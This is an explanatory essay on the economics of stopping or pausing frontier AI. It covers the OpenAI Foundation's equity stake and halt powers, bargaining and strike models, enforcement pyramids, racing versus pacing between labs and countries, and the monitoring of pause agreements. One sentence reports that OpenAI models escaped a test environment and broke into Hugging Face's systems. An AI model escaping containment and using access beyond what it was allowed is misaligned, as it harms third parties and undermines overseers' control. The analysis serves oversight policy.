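One overseer, the OpenAI Foundation, has nearly all its assets in shares of the company it oversees. The Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when a restructuring closed in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

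EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year. If halting a major release took 10% off the share price, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, or about 340 times its 2025 grants. Its directors could object to that loss for purely charitable reasons, because a lower share price means less money for medical research and the Foundation's other causes.

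The Foundation can stop a release through its Safety and Security Committee. Under the California memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A contract is also meant to give the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but the memorandum doesn't expressly mention halting a training run.

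The agreements are meant to keep the Foundation's financial loss out of these decisions. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The California memorandum applies the same rule to the committee. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director might still argue that billions of dollars in lost grants would set the mission back, so the rule may not entirely remove the Foundation's stake from the decision. The rule's scope is also uncertain, because the company's articles of incorporation leave "safety and security decisions" undefined (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate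 switch from nonprofit status*, 2026).

After the restructuring, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who attends as a non-voting observer. Stokel-Walker quotes the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill on the shared directors: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He is also only an observer at the company, so the Foundation now has a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board, which Delaware had required within a year.

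The committee has used its power in at least small ways. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the committee met no pushback. This is some evidence that the committee will accept small losses. But a delay is a much smaller loss than a cancelled release, and the public doesn't know when the committee made the requests or why.

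### The case for an overseer that owns shares

OpenAI argues that the stake aligns long-term incentives, and the argument has some merit. A disaster that ruined the company would also ruin the Foundation's holding, and the warrant pays only if the company thrives for 15 years. An owner might therefore be more careful than an official who expects to change jobs in two years.

In a rough calculation using the October 2025 valuation, a stop that took 10% off the share price would cost the Foundation $13 billion, and a disaster that made the shares worthless would cost it $130 billion. If it cared only about its shares, it would stop a release when the probability of disaster exceeded 10%. This threshold would be the same whether it owned 5% of the company or 50%, because both losses are proportional to its stake. If the Foundation also counted harm to outsiders, valued at $1,000 billion, the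 threshold would fall to 13/1,130, or about 1.2%. If it owned no shares, it would not face the $13 billion loss, and only the other drawbacks of stopping would deter it.

Owning shares in the company gives an indifferent overseer a reason to care about disasters, but makes a conscientious one slower to stop a project. This incentive is most effective for harms that would fall mainly on the company, such as a scandal that drives customers away. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so it gives them only a weak reason to prevent harms to everyone else.

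Ownership may also bring better information. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a bank that supplies all the capital monitors the project more closely because it keeps the whole benefit. This monitoring makes the finished project more valuable, so the bank becomes more willing to make the second payment. If the bank has to bring in a second lender and share the return, it monitors less, and finishing a poor project may no longer be worth the payment. That makes the threat to cut off funds credible, but good projects that are slow to pay off may also lose their funding. Monitoring for danger, by contrast, can raise the overseer's estimate of the risk and make a stop more likely.

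At OpenAI, the California memorandum entitles Kolter, regardless of the shares, to everything the company's board regularly receives and any further safety information it is given. It is less clear whether the committee can use this information. The campaign Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures that led to this incident.

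The stake and the power to stop can also be legally separated. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors through a special class of share, Class N, and Bracy points out that it could sell its whole 26% stake and keep that control. Selling would give it money for grants that no longer depended on the next release, although selling so many shares quickly would probably lower the price. At Anthropic, the trust that appoints four of the seven directors is designed to have trustees with no financial interest in the company, which removes one reason to hesitate before stopping a project. However, Stokel-Walker reports that it is unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

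## Bargaining when a stop hurts both sides

An overseer and a developer usually negotiate how much outside testing a model needs, who sees the results and how fast updates may go out. Even if neither wants a stop, what each would lose from one can affect the terms they agree on.

### What a believed threat is worth

Suppose running the hospital model for another year creates 100 units of value, which the licence terms divide between the overseer and the developer. Stricter terms give the overseer a larger share. For simplicity, assume that tightening the terms takes as much from the developer as it gives to the overseer.

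The mathematician John Nash published the standard solution to this kind of problem in 1950. It depends on the threat point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails and the threatener carries out the threat. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the threat point. When the sides can transfer value one for one, each gets its threat-point payoff plus half of the total gain from agreement.

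Suppose a deal between the overseer and the developer is worth 100. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the 100 equally. If failing to agree would instead lead to a stop, the overseer would lose 20 and the developer 60, for a combined payoff of −80. The deal improves on that by 180, and each side takes 90 of the improvement. The overseer ends up with 70 and the developer with 30.

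In general, if the overseer would lose C from a stop and the developer would lose D, the overseer gets 50 + (D − C)/2, so the threat gains it half the difference between the two losses. If both would lose 60, the threat gains the overseer nothing. If the overseer would lose 80 and the developer 60, the overseer gets only 40, and the threat benefits the developer. An overseer's dependence on the project therefore weakens its position in every negotiation. Each extra 10 it would lose from a stop reduces what it gets by 5, even if no stop ever happens.

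In the 1950 version the threat point was simply given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where each side chooses its threat before they bargain. With some invented losses, the overseer's choice might look like this:

| Threatened stop | Overseer's loss | Developer's loss | Overseer's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the deployment | 20 | 60 | 70 |
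| Halt the next training run | 5 | 40 | 67.5 |
| Revoke the licence | 70 | 100 | 65 |

Revocation would hurt the developer most, but it is the weakest of these threats because the overseer's own loss weakens its bargaining position. When the developer can only comply or defy, a believed threat cannot be too large. In a negotiation, however, the developer can answer that the overseer also has a great deal to lose. The developer can also make a threat of its own, such as withdrawing the model from hospitals that have no substitute.

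This all assumes that the threats are binding. In the 1953 model, if the talks fail, both sides must do what they threatened, whether or not they still want to. That is a strong assumption for a ministry that would have to close wards. Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* to two parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. A regulator that renews the same developer's licence every year may therefore come closer to the 70:30 split than a treaty partner that expects one confrontation.

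### The option to walk away

The overseer's position is weaker without binding threats. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which two sides take turns making offers and delay reduces the value of any deal. Under Selten's test, which the paper applies to these games, a threat to end the talks is believed only if the player would gain by ending them. If the two sides are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, they agree at once on a nearly equal split; if one side is more patient, it gets more.

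Now suppose either side can leave for good after refusing an offer. By what economists call the outside option principle, the right to leave matters only if leaving is worth more to a bargainer than the deal it would get anyway. If it is, the other side offers just enough to match that value. Revocation would leave the overseer at −20, while it could get 50 by continuing to bargain, so the developer ignores the possibility of revocation and the split returns to 50:50.

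The two theories give quite different results, here with equally patient bargainers:

| Overseer's payoff from leaving | Developer's payoff if the overseer leaves | Overseer's share if this is the threat point | Overseer's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −60 | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | 0 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

The last row might describe a ministry that could get 60 by moving its hospitals to another developer's model. Under the principle, finding that alternative gains the ministry 10, while finding one worth only 30 would gain it nothing.

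Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two methods in the laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment*. Economists had often used the outside option as the threat point in Nash's formula. The strategic theory predicted that the option would not affect the final deal unless a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. This prediction did well compared with the older method.

A later experiment, reported in Kahn and Murnighan's (1993) *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied how much delay cost the players, what they could get elsewhere, how likely the talks were to break down, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the players often failed to get all the value available. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. But where the theory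 predicted a difference between two versions of the game, behaviour tended to differ in the same direction. The principle therefore probably predicts fairly well whether a threat to leave will help, but predicts the exact terms poorly.

It also depends on when a player can leave. In the version above, a player can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model by Shaked in which a player can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone. That model has some equilibria in which the other side believes a "final offer" and others in which it doesn't. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* has a similar result for a worker who has a better offer from another employer and can leave after any rejection. If both sides are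 patient enough, they may settle on any wage between the outside offer and the whole surplus, or the worker may leave. A law that makes the regulator hear the developer's reply before revoking a licence may therefore weaken the regulator's ultimatum, though it also helps to prevent a mistaken stop.

With more than two parties, some of them could leave together. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive from axioms a solution in which what such a group could get by leaving limits the possible deals but does not raise the baseline for measuring anyone's gains. Under this solution, if twenty hospitals could jointly buy another model, any deal would have to give them at least what that model offers, but they could not expect extra for being able to leave.

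### Pausing while the talks continue

Unlike revocation, a temporary pause leaves the two sides still negotiating. It changes what each side receives in the meantime, which can alter the bargain even if nobody has made a binding threat. Economists have studied this effect in strikes.

Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, and Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, built nearly the same model. A union and a firm have an old wage contract and take turns proposing a new one. After each rejection, the union decides whether to strike for that period. If it strikes, both sides get nothing; otherwise, both get their shares under the old contract.

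An overseer with a power to pause is in the union's position. Suppose the model creates 100 of value a year, of which the current licence terms leave 20 for the overseer and 80 for the developer, and that both get nothing during a pause. If the two are equally patient and make offers in quick succession, the outcome depends on when both expect the overseer to pause:

| When the overseer pauses | Overseer's share of 100 under the new terms |
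|---|---|
| Never | 20 |
| After every rejected offer | 50 |
| Only when the developer rejects the overseer's offer | 60 |

An overseer that never pauses gets no improvement, because the developer loses nothing by keeping the old terms. The overseer does better by pausing only when the developer refuses its offer than by pausing at every disagreement. The developer then loses by refusing, while the overseer still receives its 20 a year when it turns down an offer and waits for a better one. Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2012), in *Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions*, mention Bolt's later correction that this strategy has to be modified if the union is more patient than the firm.

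An overseer gives up about 0.4 for each week it pauses, which it could have kept by doing nothing. It pauses anyway because both sides expect that failing to pause when the developer anticipates it would convince the developer that the overseer never will. The developer would then offer the old terms from then on, and the overseer would get 20 a year instead of 60, so giving up 0.4 is clearly worthwhile. An overseer that cares little about the future would not make this sacrifice, and its threat would fail.

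The same reasoning shows why several outcomes are possible. If both sides expect the overseer never to pause, one week's pause would change nothing, so it doesn't pause. If both expect it to pause after a refusal, it does. Neither expectation is irrational, and the payoffs do not determine which will hold.

Long, wasteful pauses are also possible, even though each side knows everything about the other. Suppose both expect a long pause followed by terms somewhere in the middle. If the overseer gives up early, the developer treats it as an overseer that never pauses, and the overseer gets 20. If the developer gives up early, it must accept the overseer's best terms and gets 40. Each side will therefore sit through the pause as long as it still expects to get at least as much over the whole relationship as it would by giving up early. The two amounts add up to 60, so up to about 40% of the value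 can be lost before they agree.

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, asked more generally when this can happen. In ordinary bargaining, the players cannot punish someone for accepting an offer, so a bargainer accepts anything at least as good as refusing, and there is only one outcome. When the players also choose how to act towards each other during a disagreement, they can reward or punish past conduct. In one example, a player can take an action during the disagreement that lowers its own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.6. The other player can make up the 0.2 in its next offer and still gain, so they can sustain the action, and the player who benefits from it can hold out for a larger share. In a second example, the action lowers the first player's payoff by 1.1 and raises the other's by 0.9. Making up the loss would take more than the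 other player gains, and the only equilibrium is an immediate agreement. Whether the players can sustain the action does not depend on how much the final deal is worth.

We have good reason to be careful with these models. In *Why Are There Strikes?*, Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) find the strategies in Fernandez and Glazer's model hard to justify in the real world, and say it has so many equilibria that prediction is nearly impossible. The clearest lesson they draw from it is that strikes can last longer when the old wage is low and the firm is profitable. By that reasoning, pauses could last longest when a very profitable developer works under very loose terms.

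Real strikes may have simpler causes. Chun and colleagues quote the economist John Hicks, who thought most of them were "doubtless the result of faulty negotiation". They also discuss strikes that arise because a union doesn't know how much the firm can afford. A strike then separates the firms that can't pay from those that only say they can't. But some laboratory evidence suggests that disagreements can occur without hidden information. Ozkardas and Rusinowska cite an experiment by Sopher in which pairs divided a shrinking sum of money. The theory predicted no disagreements, but they were frequent and persisted as the games went on.

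A small commitment can reduce the number of possible outcomes. Ozkardas and Rusinowska describe a variant by Holden in which the union is committed to striking for two periods unless the sides agree sooner, and the game then has only one equilibrium. An overseer whose rules set a minimum length for any pause would be in a similar position.

Preparation also affects the terms. Cramton and Tracy, in *Wage bargaining with time varying threats*, consider disputes in which the cost of a strike changes over time, for instance because the firm has stockpiled 30 days of goods. The settlement reflects an average of the threats, weighted by how long each lasts. Suppose the developer would lose 60 from a pause, and the overseer would lose 10 while the hospitals' backup procedures held out and 70 afterwards. The overseer would get 75 by Nash's formula if only the early losses mattered, 45 if only the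 later ones did, and 60 if the two phases counted equally. Paying hospitals to keep longer backups would improve the overseer's terms even if the overseer never paused the model. The developer can also prepare, by building up cash or finding customers outside the overseer's reach.

### A threat left to chance

Some stops would hurt the overseer too much for any of this to make them believable. Suppose the overseer would lose 50 from a full stop and gain only 10 from the safety measure in dispute. The developer would lose 100 from a stop and gains 5 by refusing the measure. The developer will not believe that the overseer would accept a loss of 50 to gain 10, but even a small chance of a stop would be enough to make it give way.

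In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener begins something that might end in disaster and does not fully control whether it does. Suppose a full stop would lose the overseer 50 and the developer 100. With a 10% risk of a full stop, the overseer loses 5 on average, which is less than the 10 it hopes to gain, and the developer loses 10, which is more than the 5 it gets by refusing. Any risk between 5% and 20% is enough to move the developer and still bearable for the overseer.

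That range does not always exist. If the overseer lost 200 from a stop, the highest risk it could bear would be 5%, and with any larger loss no risk would be both bearable and effective. Both the overseer's dependence and anything that makes defiance more profitable narrow the range.

The risk has to come from something the overseer can start but not easily call off. The overseer can't create it by drawing lots itself, because if the draw favoured a stop, it would still have to choose between losing 50 and backing down, and it would back down. A court would also disapprove of a regulator that stopped projects at random.

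There are several plausible ways for this to happen:

- The regulator refers the breach to an independent prosecutor or panel that does not answer to the ministry and may order a stop.
- It publishes the missing evaluation's details, after which insurers may withdraw cover, or patients may sue and win an injunction.
- It lets a licence run on short extensions that several bodies have to sign, so that one refusal or one missed deadline ends it.
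- It begins a short pause that may become permanent if hospitals find they can manage without the model or customers leave.

In each case the overseer can defend its step as reasonable. But nobody can set the risk at 10%, or even measure it. Suppose the overseer believes that a referral carries a 10% risk and the developer thinks it is 3%. The developer refuses to concede, because its expected loss of 3 is less than its gain of 5. If the real risk is 30%, the overseer has accepted an expected loss of 15 and gained nothing. In three cases out of ten, they get a stop that neither side wanted and together lose 150.

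Misjudging the other side's patience can be just as bad. Suppose each week of the dispute adds a 2% chance of a full stop. The overseer loses 1 on average by continuing for another week and would gain 10 if the developer gave way, so it continues if it thinks the chance of that happening within the week is above 10%. The developer loses 2 on average for a possible gain of 5, so it needs a better than 40% chance that the overseer will drop the matter. If each keeps expecting the other to give in soon, both keep going. The accumulated risk of a full stop is about 6% after three weeks, 20% after eleven weeks, and 41% after half a year. Neither side ever decides to run a 41% risk, because each weekly decision takes into account only the next week's 2%.

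### Starting with small penalties

An overseer can also choose a smaller penalty that it is certain to impose. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, recommends an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal penalties, then suspends the licence, and at the top revokes it. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it cooperates, so most cases should end near the bottom.

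Small steps are easier to believe because they cost the regulator little, but they also hurt the developer less. In the hospital case, the regulator lost 3 by letting a breach stand and the developer saved 2 by skipping the evaluation. Suppose that each penalty below, once imposed, brings the regulator losses only from the penalty itself:

| Step | Regulator's loss | Developer's loss | Will the regulator do it? | Is it enough to make the developer comply? |
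|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Fine | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Ban on signing up new hospitals | 1 | 4 | yes | yes |
| One-week pause | 2.5 | 6 | yes | yes |
| Revocation | 8 | 10 | no | yes |

The ban on new hospitals adopting the model is enough here. It spares the hospitals that already depend on the model, so most of the loss falls on the developer. A regulator with only the letter, the fine and revocation could get nothing from this developer, even though its harshest penalty would be the same. An overseer that depends on a project may gain more from adding intermediate penalties than from making the final one harsher.

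Backward induction casts some doubt on Braithwaite's idea that severe powers held in reserve make gentle pressure work. Escalating step by step does not in itself make revoking a developer's licence hurt the regulator any less. If the developer knows that the regulator will never revoke the licence, a pause is the harshest sanction it faces, and a developer that can live with a pause has nothing further to fear.

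A regulator that escalates in steps and uses each one to prepare for the next can make its threat of revocation credible, even if it was not credible at the start. A developer that has ignored a letter, a fine and a ban has shown that the breach was no accident, and a minister who then backs down will look weaker than one who never started. The months spent on these steps also give hospitals time to restore their old procedures, which would cut the regulator's loss from revocation from 8 to 2 and make the threat believable.

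A short pause also reveals information. Chun and colleagues describe a model by Sanchez-Pages in which a union and a firm use a trial strike to gauge each other's strength before settling or fighting on. A weekend without the AI model would show both the ministry and the developer how well the hospitals cope. If they coped badly, the developer would find the regulator's later threats harder to believe.

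The pyramid works poorly for urgent dangers. If the breach carries a 1% chance each month of a harm of 100, and each step takes two months, about 8 in expected harm accumulates over the four steps before the regulator reaches the top. Developers may also treat small fines as an ordinary business expense. When one failure could do irreversible damage, the regulator may need to start with a pause and accept that some developers will find this heavy-handed.

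### The assurance that compliance will end the stop

The regulator's threat relies on an implied promise that the developer will keep its licence if it complies. How much the developer must trust that promise depends on what it would lose. The hospital developer loses 2 by complying and 10 if its licence is revoked. Let q be the chance that it loses the licence after defying the regulator and r the chance that it loses it even after complying. It complies if 2 + 10r is less than 10q, so q must exceed r by more than 20 percentage points. With q at 50%, the threat works if r is 10% and fails if r is 40%. An overseer that seems eager to stop the project whatever the developer does may therefore get less compliance than one that seems less eager.

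During a pause, the overseer may be tempted to break its promise to allow a restart once the developer has done the evaluation. The developer is losing money every day, so the overseer could ask for one more concession first. A developer that foresees this has less reason to do the evaluation. The strike models avoid this problem by assuming that an accepted offer binds both sides. In Busch and Wen's model, for example, the agreement fixes their shares permanently.

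Good backup procedures make a regulator's threat to stop the model believable because they help it bear a pause, but they also make it easier to leave the model off, so the developer has less reason to trust the regulator's promise to restart it. A regulator that has learned to manage without the model needs some reason other than wanting it back to keep that promise, and the developer will want to know what that reason is.

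The regulator can help by stating before the pause exactly which test results will end it and setting a deadline for its own decision. It could let an outside body judge whether the developer has met the conditions, or restore the service in stages, so that the developer regains some business as it completes each piece of work. It is harder to settle in advance what happens if an evaluation finds a new danger. Promising to restart regardless would be reckless, but an exception for new dangers gives the developer a reason to fear a thorough test. A partial remedy is to limit the exception to dangers above a stated level of severity and promise that the model can keep running while the developer fixes lesser problems by a deadline.

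## Stopping while a rival continues

A government is deciding whether to halt a training run at its country's leading AI developer. It estimates a 20% chance that the run will cause a harm of 100, and halting the run would cost it 8. It halts the run because the expected harm of 20 exceeds the cost of 8, which meets the stopping condition, pH > C.

Now suppose a developer abroad is building a similar model and will carry on regardless. The overall probability of the harm is still 20% if both continue, and 15% if only the foreign developer does. Halting the run at home now removes an expected harm of only 5. The government also gives up its country's lead, which it values at 6, so the cost of stopping rises to 14. The condition becomes

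(p − p′)H > C,

where p′ is the probability of harm that remains after the stop. Since 5 is less than 14, the government will not halt the run, and the developer at home can work this out. If the foreign developer is more reckless and the stop lets it take the lead, p′ may even exceed p.

Gan simulates this problem for a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, the simulated probability of a global catastrophe is 80% when both race and 29% when the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. If each country's project stays dangerous until that country has finished, the same pause only reduces the probability from 99% to 94%. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the probability that the leader's own project causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows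 the leader most when its models are most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

### The dispute over pausing without China

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts a pause only if China joins it. In his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a post the following Sunday, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he opposed a unilateral pause by Anthropic or the US industry but supported a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought such a pause very unlikely, and expected slower progress through regulation in democracies and export controls on chips. The post is more favourable to a pause than the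 essay, whose other reasons, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, would also count against a global pause.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, replied to the November essay that the United States should first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The country should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so some deal with China is probably necessary anyway.

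The implied argument is that an early pause makes a deal more likely, because the United States would give up part of its lead by pausing, and a government that was only trying to slow China down would be reluctant to do that. But a country that has already stopped has less to offer in exchange for the other side's restraint. China could benefit from the lower risk and keep developing AI, unless it believed that the United States would start again.

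China's first reaction to Amodei's plans gives little support to either side. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry attacked his September essay, in which he had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. An analyst in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) called China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Neither reaction shows how China would respond to an actual US pause.

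### Two firms and a shared danger

Companies in the same country have a similar problem. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

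In their model, each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability always rises faster than the threshold.

The danger depends on the more capable firm. While that firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the chance of a disaster per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the firm's existing model remains risky until safety catches up.

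Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both therefore earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of plans:

- **Racing:** both firms always develop at full speed.
- **Pacing:** a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race to some distance above the threshold, but then pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up. Once level, the firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it they pause, but if they are far above it they race, because waiting would take too long.

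Two comparisons decide which plans can last. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoids the hazard. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, since its rival's progress hurts it either way. Fudenberg and Koh convert the changing hazard of a race that starts at the threshold into one constant rate, the effective hazard. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the three regions are:

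| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't keep pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, but racing is not |

In the lowest region, the firms would rather both race than both pace. The model counts only lost profits, so outsiders might still want the firms to slow down. An overseer acting for outsiders would have to restrain both firms.

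Expectations matter most in the middle region. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing forever from a tie at the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm, as a multiple of its initial rate of profit, and racing forever is worth about 0.34. Suppose a firm with a small lead paces until its rival draws level, but the rival keeps racing, so the leader has to race too. The leader ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, a loss of about 1.5%. If both firms paced from a tie, each would gain about 16% over racing. A board that cares mainly about profit would therefore pause its company's work only if it expected the rival to do the same.

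Firms in this region can also pace under a threat to race forever if either departs from the plan. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. In the highest region, racing is no longer the best reply, but the firms don't need the threat because a leader would slow down for a while even against a racing rival. Even when the hazard is high, the leader races forever under the pacing plan if capabilities are already far above the threshold. An overseer that waits too long may therefore find that restraint is no longer worthwhile.

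### Hidden progress

When each firm in the middle region can see what the other is doing, a firm that expects its rival to pace also prefers to pace. Their situation therefore differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to that dilemma, and secrecy can turn the situation into one.

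Suppose a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the model, after a lag of L. The firm can then race unseen for the whole lag and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but the lead lasts until a disaster ends the contest. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, compared with 0.40 for pacing. The value of cheating rises to 0.38 if the rival takes a quarter of a period to notice, where a period is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. It reaches 0.40 at a lag of about 0.61 of a period. If the lag is longer, each firm would cheat, even though both would be better off pacing together. At a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing fails once the lag exceeds about 0.09 of a period, so firms that see only a moderate danger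 need to watch each other much more closely.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Anthropic has made that commitment. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes such evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Evaluators help most if rivals have them too and if reports come quickly, since an evaluator who reports only at release does not shorten the lag.

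### When a threat to restart is credible

Between countries, the usual threat against cheating on a pause is to end one's own. Lifland's plan also needs this threat, because China has more reason to negotiate if it expects the United States to resume. Gan's model shows what makes the threat credible.

Two countries agree to pause, and either can then develop in secret. Each values survival at 1 and control over what follows at 4. They share control equally if both pause or both develop, but a country that develops alone gets all of it. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The probability of a catastrophe, which would destroy everything of value, is 10% if neither country develops, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

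| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both develop | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It develops and the other stays paused | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| It stays paused and the other develops | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A country that catches the other cheating can restart and get 1.0, or stay paused and get 0.6, so it restarts. In general, let Y be the value of survival, Z the value of control, s the country's share of control in a race, and k the extra cost of developing instead of pausing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of catastrophe when one and both countries develop. Restarting is better if

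(1 − p₂)(Y + sZ) − k > (1 − p₁)Y,

which simplifies to

(1 − p₂)sZ > k + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the control the country recovers by restarting, allowing for the chance that nobody survives. The right side is the added cost of development plus the added danger to everything else the country values. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

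Greater danger makes a threat to stop more credible and a threat to restart less credible. With the other numbers unchanged, the restart threat fails once p₂ exceeds about 53%. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the simulations, where racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused and let the other side win, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. About six months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat to restart credible.

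If a government pauses because it thinks a race would probably be catastrophic, China might conclude that the same fear would keep that government from resuming. Lifland's suggestion of resuming as slowly as possible partly addresses this problem, since a slow restart adds less risk than an all-out race. China would also have less reason to cheat if it shared the fear.

### An agreement with an expiry date

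The threat to restart works only if the other country's cheating is detected in time. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. If the probability of timely detection is x, cheating brings 3.2 − 2.2x on average, which equals 2.5 when x is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter a country even if it would miss most attempts. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, which may be too high for governments that think one success would be decisive.

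"In time" means before the follower overtakes the paused leader. The follower is six months behind when the pause starts but takes 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

Even if both sides comply, the catch-up time shrinks. They keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore moves faster, so monitoring has to find it sooner, which costs more:

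| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country gets 1.0. Cooperation would give each of them 1.5 more than that before the cost of monitoring, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. From then on, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

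Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart after an alarm, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Agreement is harder to sustain between rivals that are closer in strength. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it is possible at the baseline monitoring cost.

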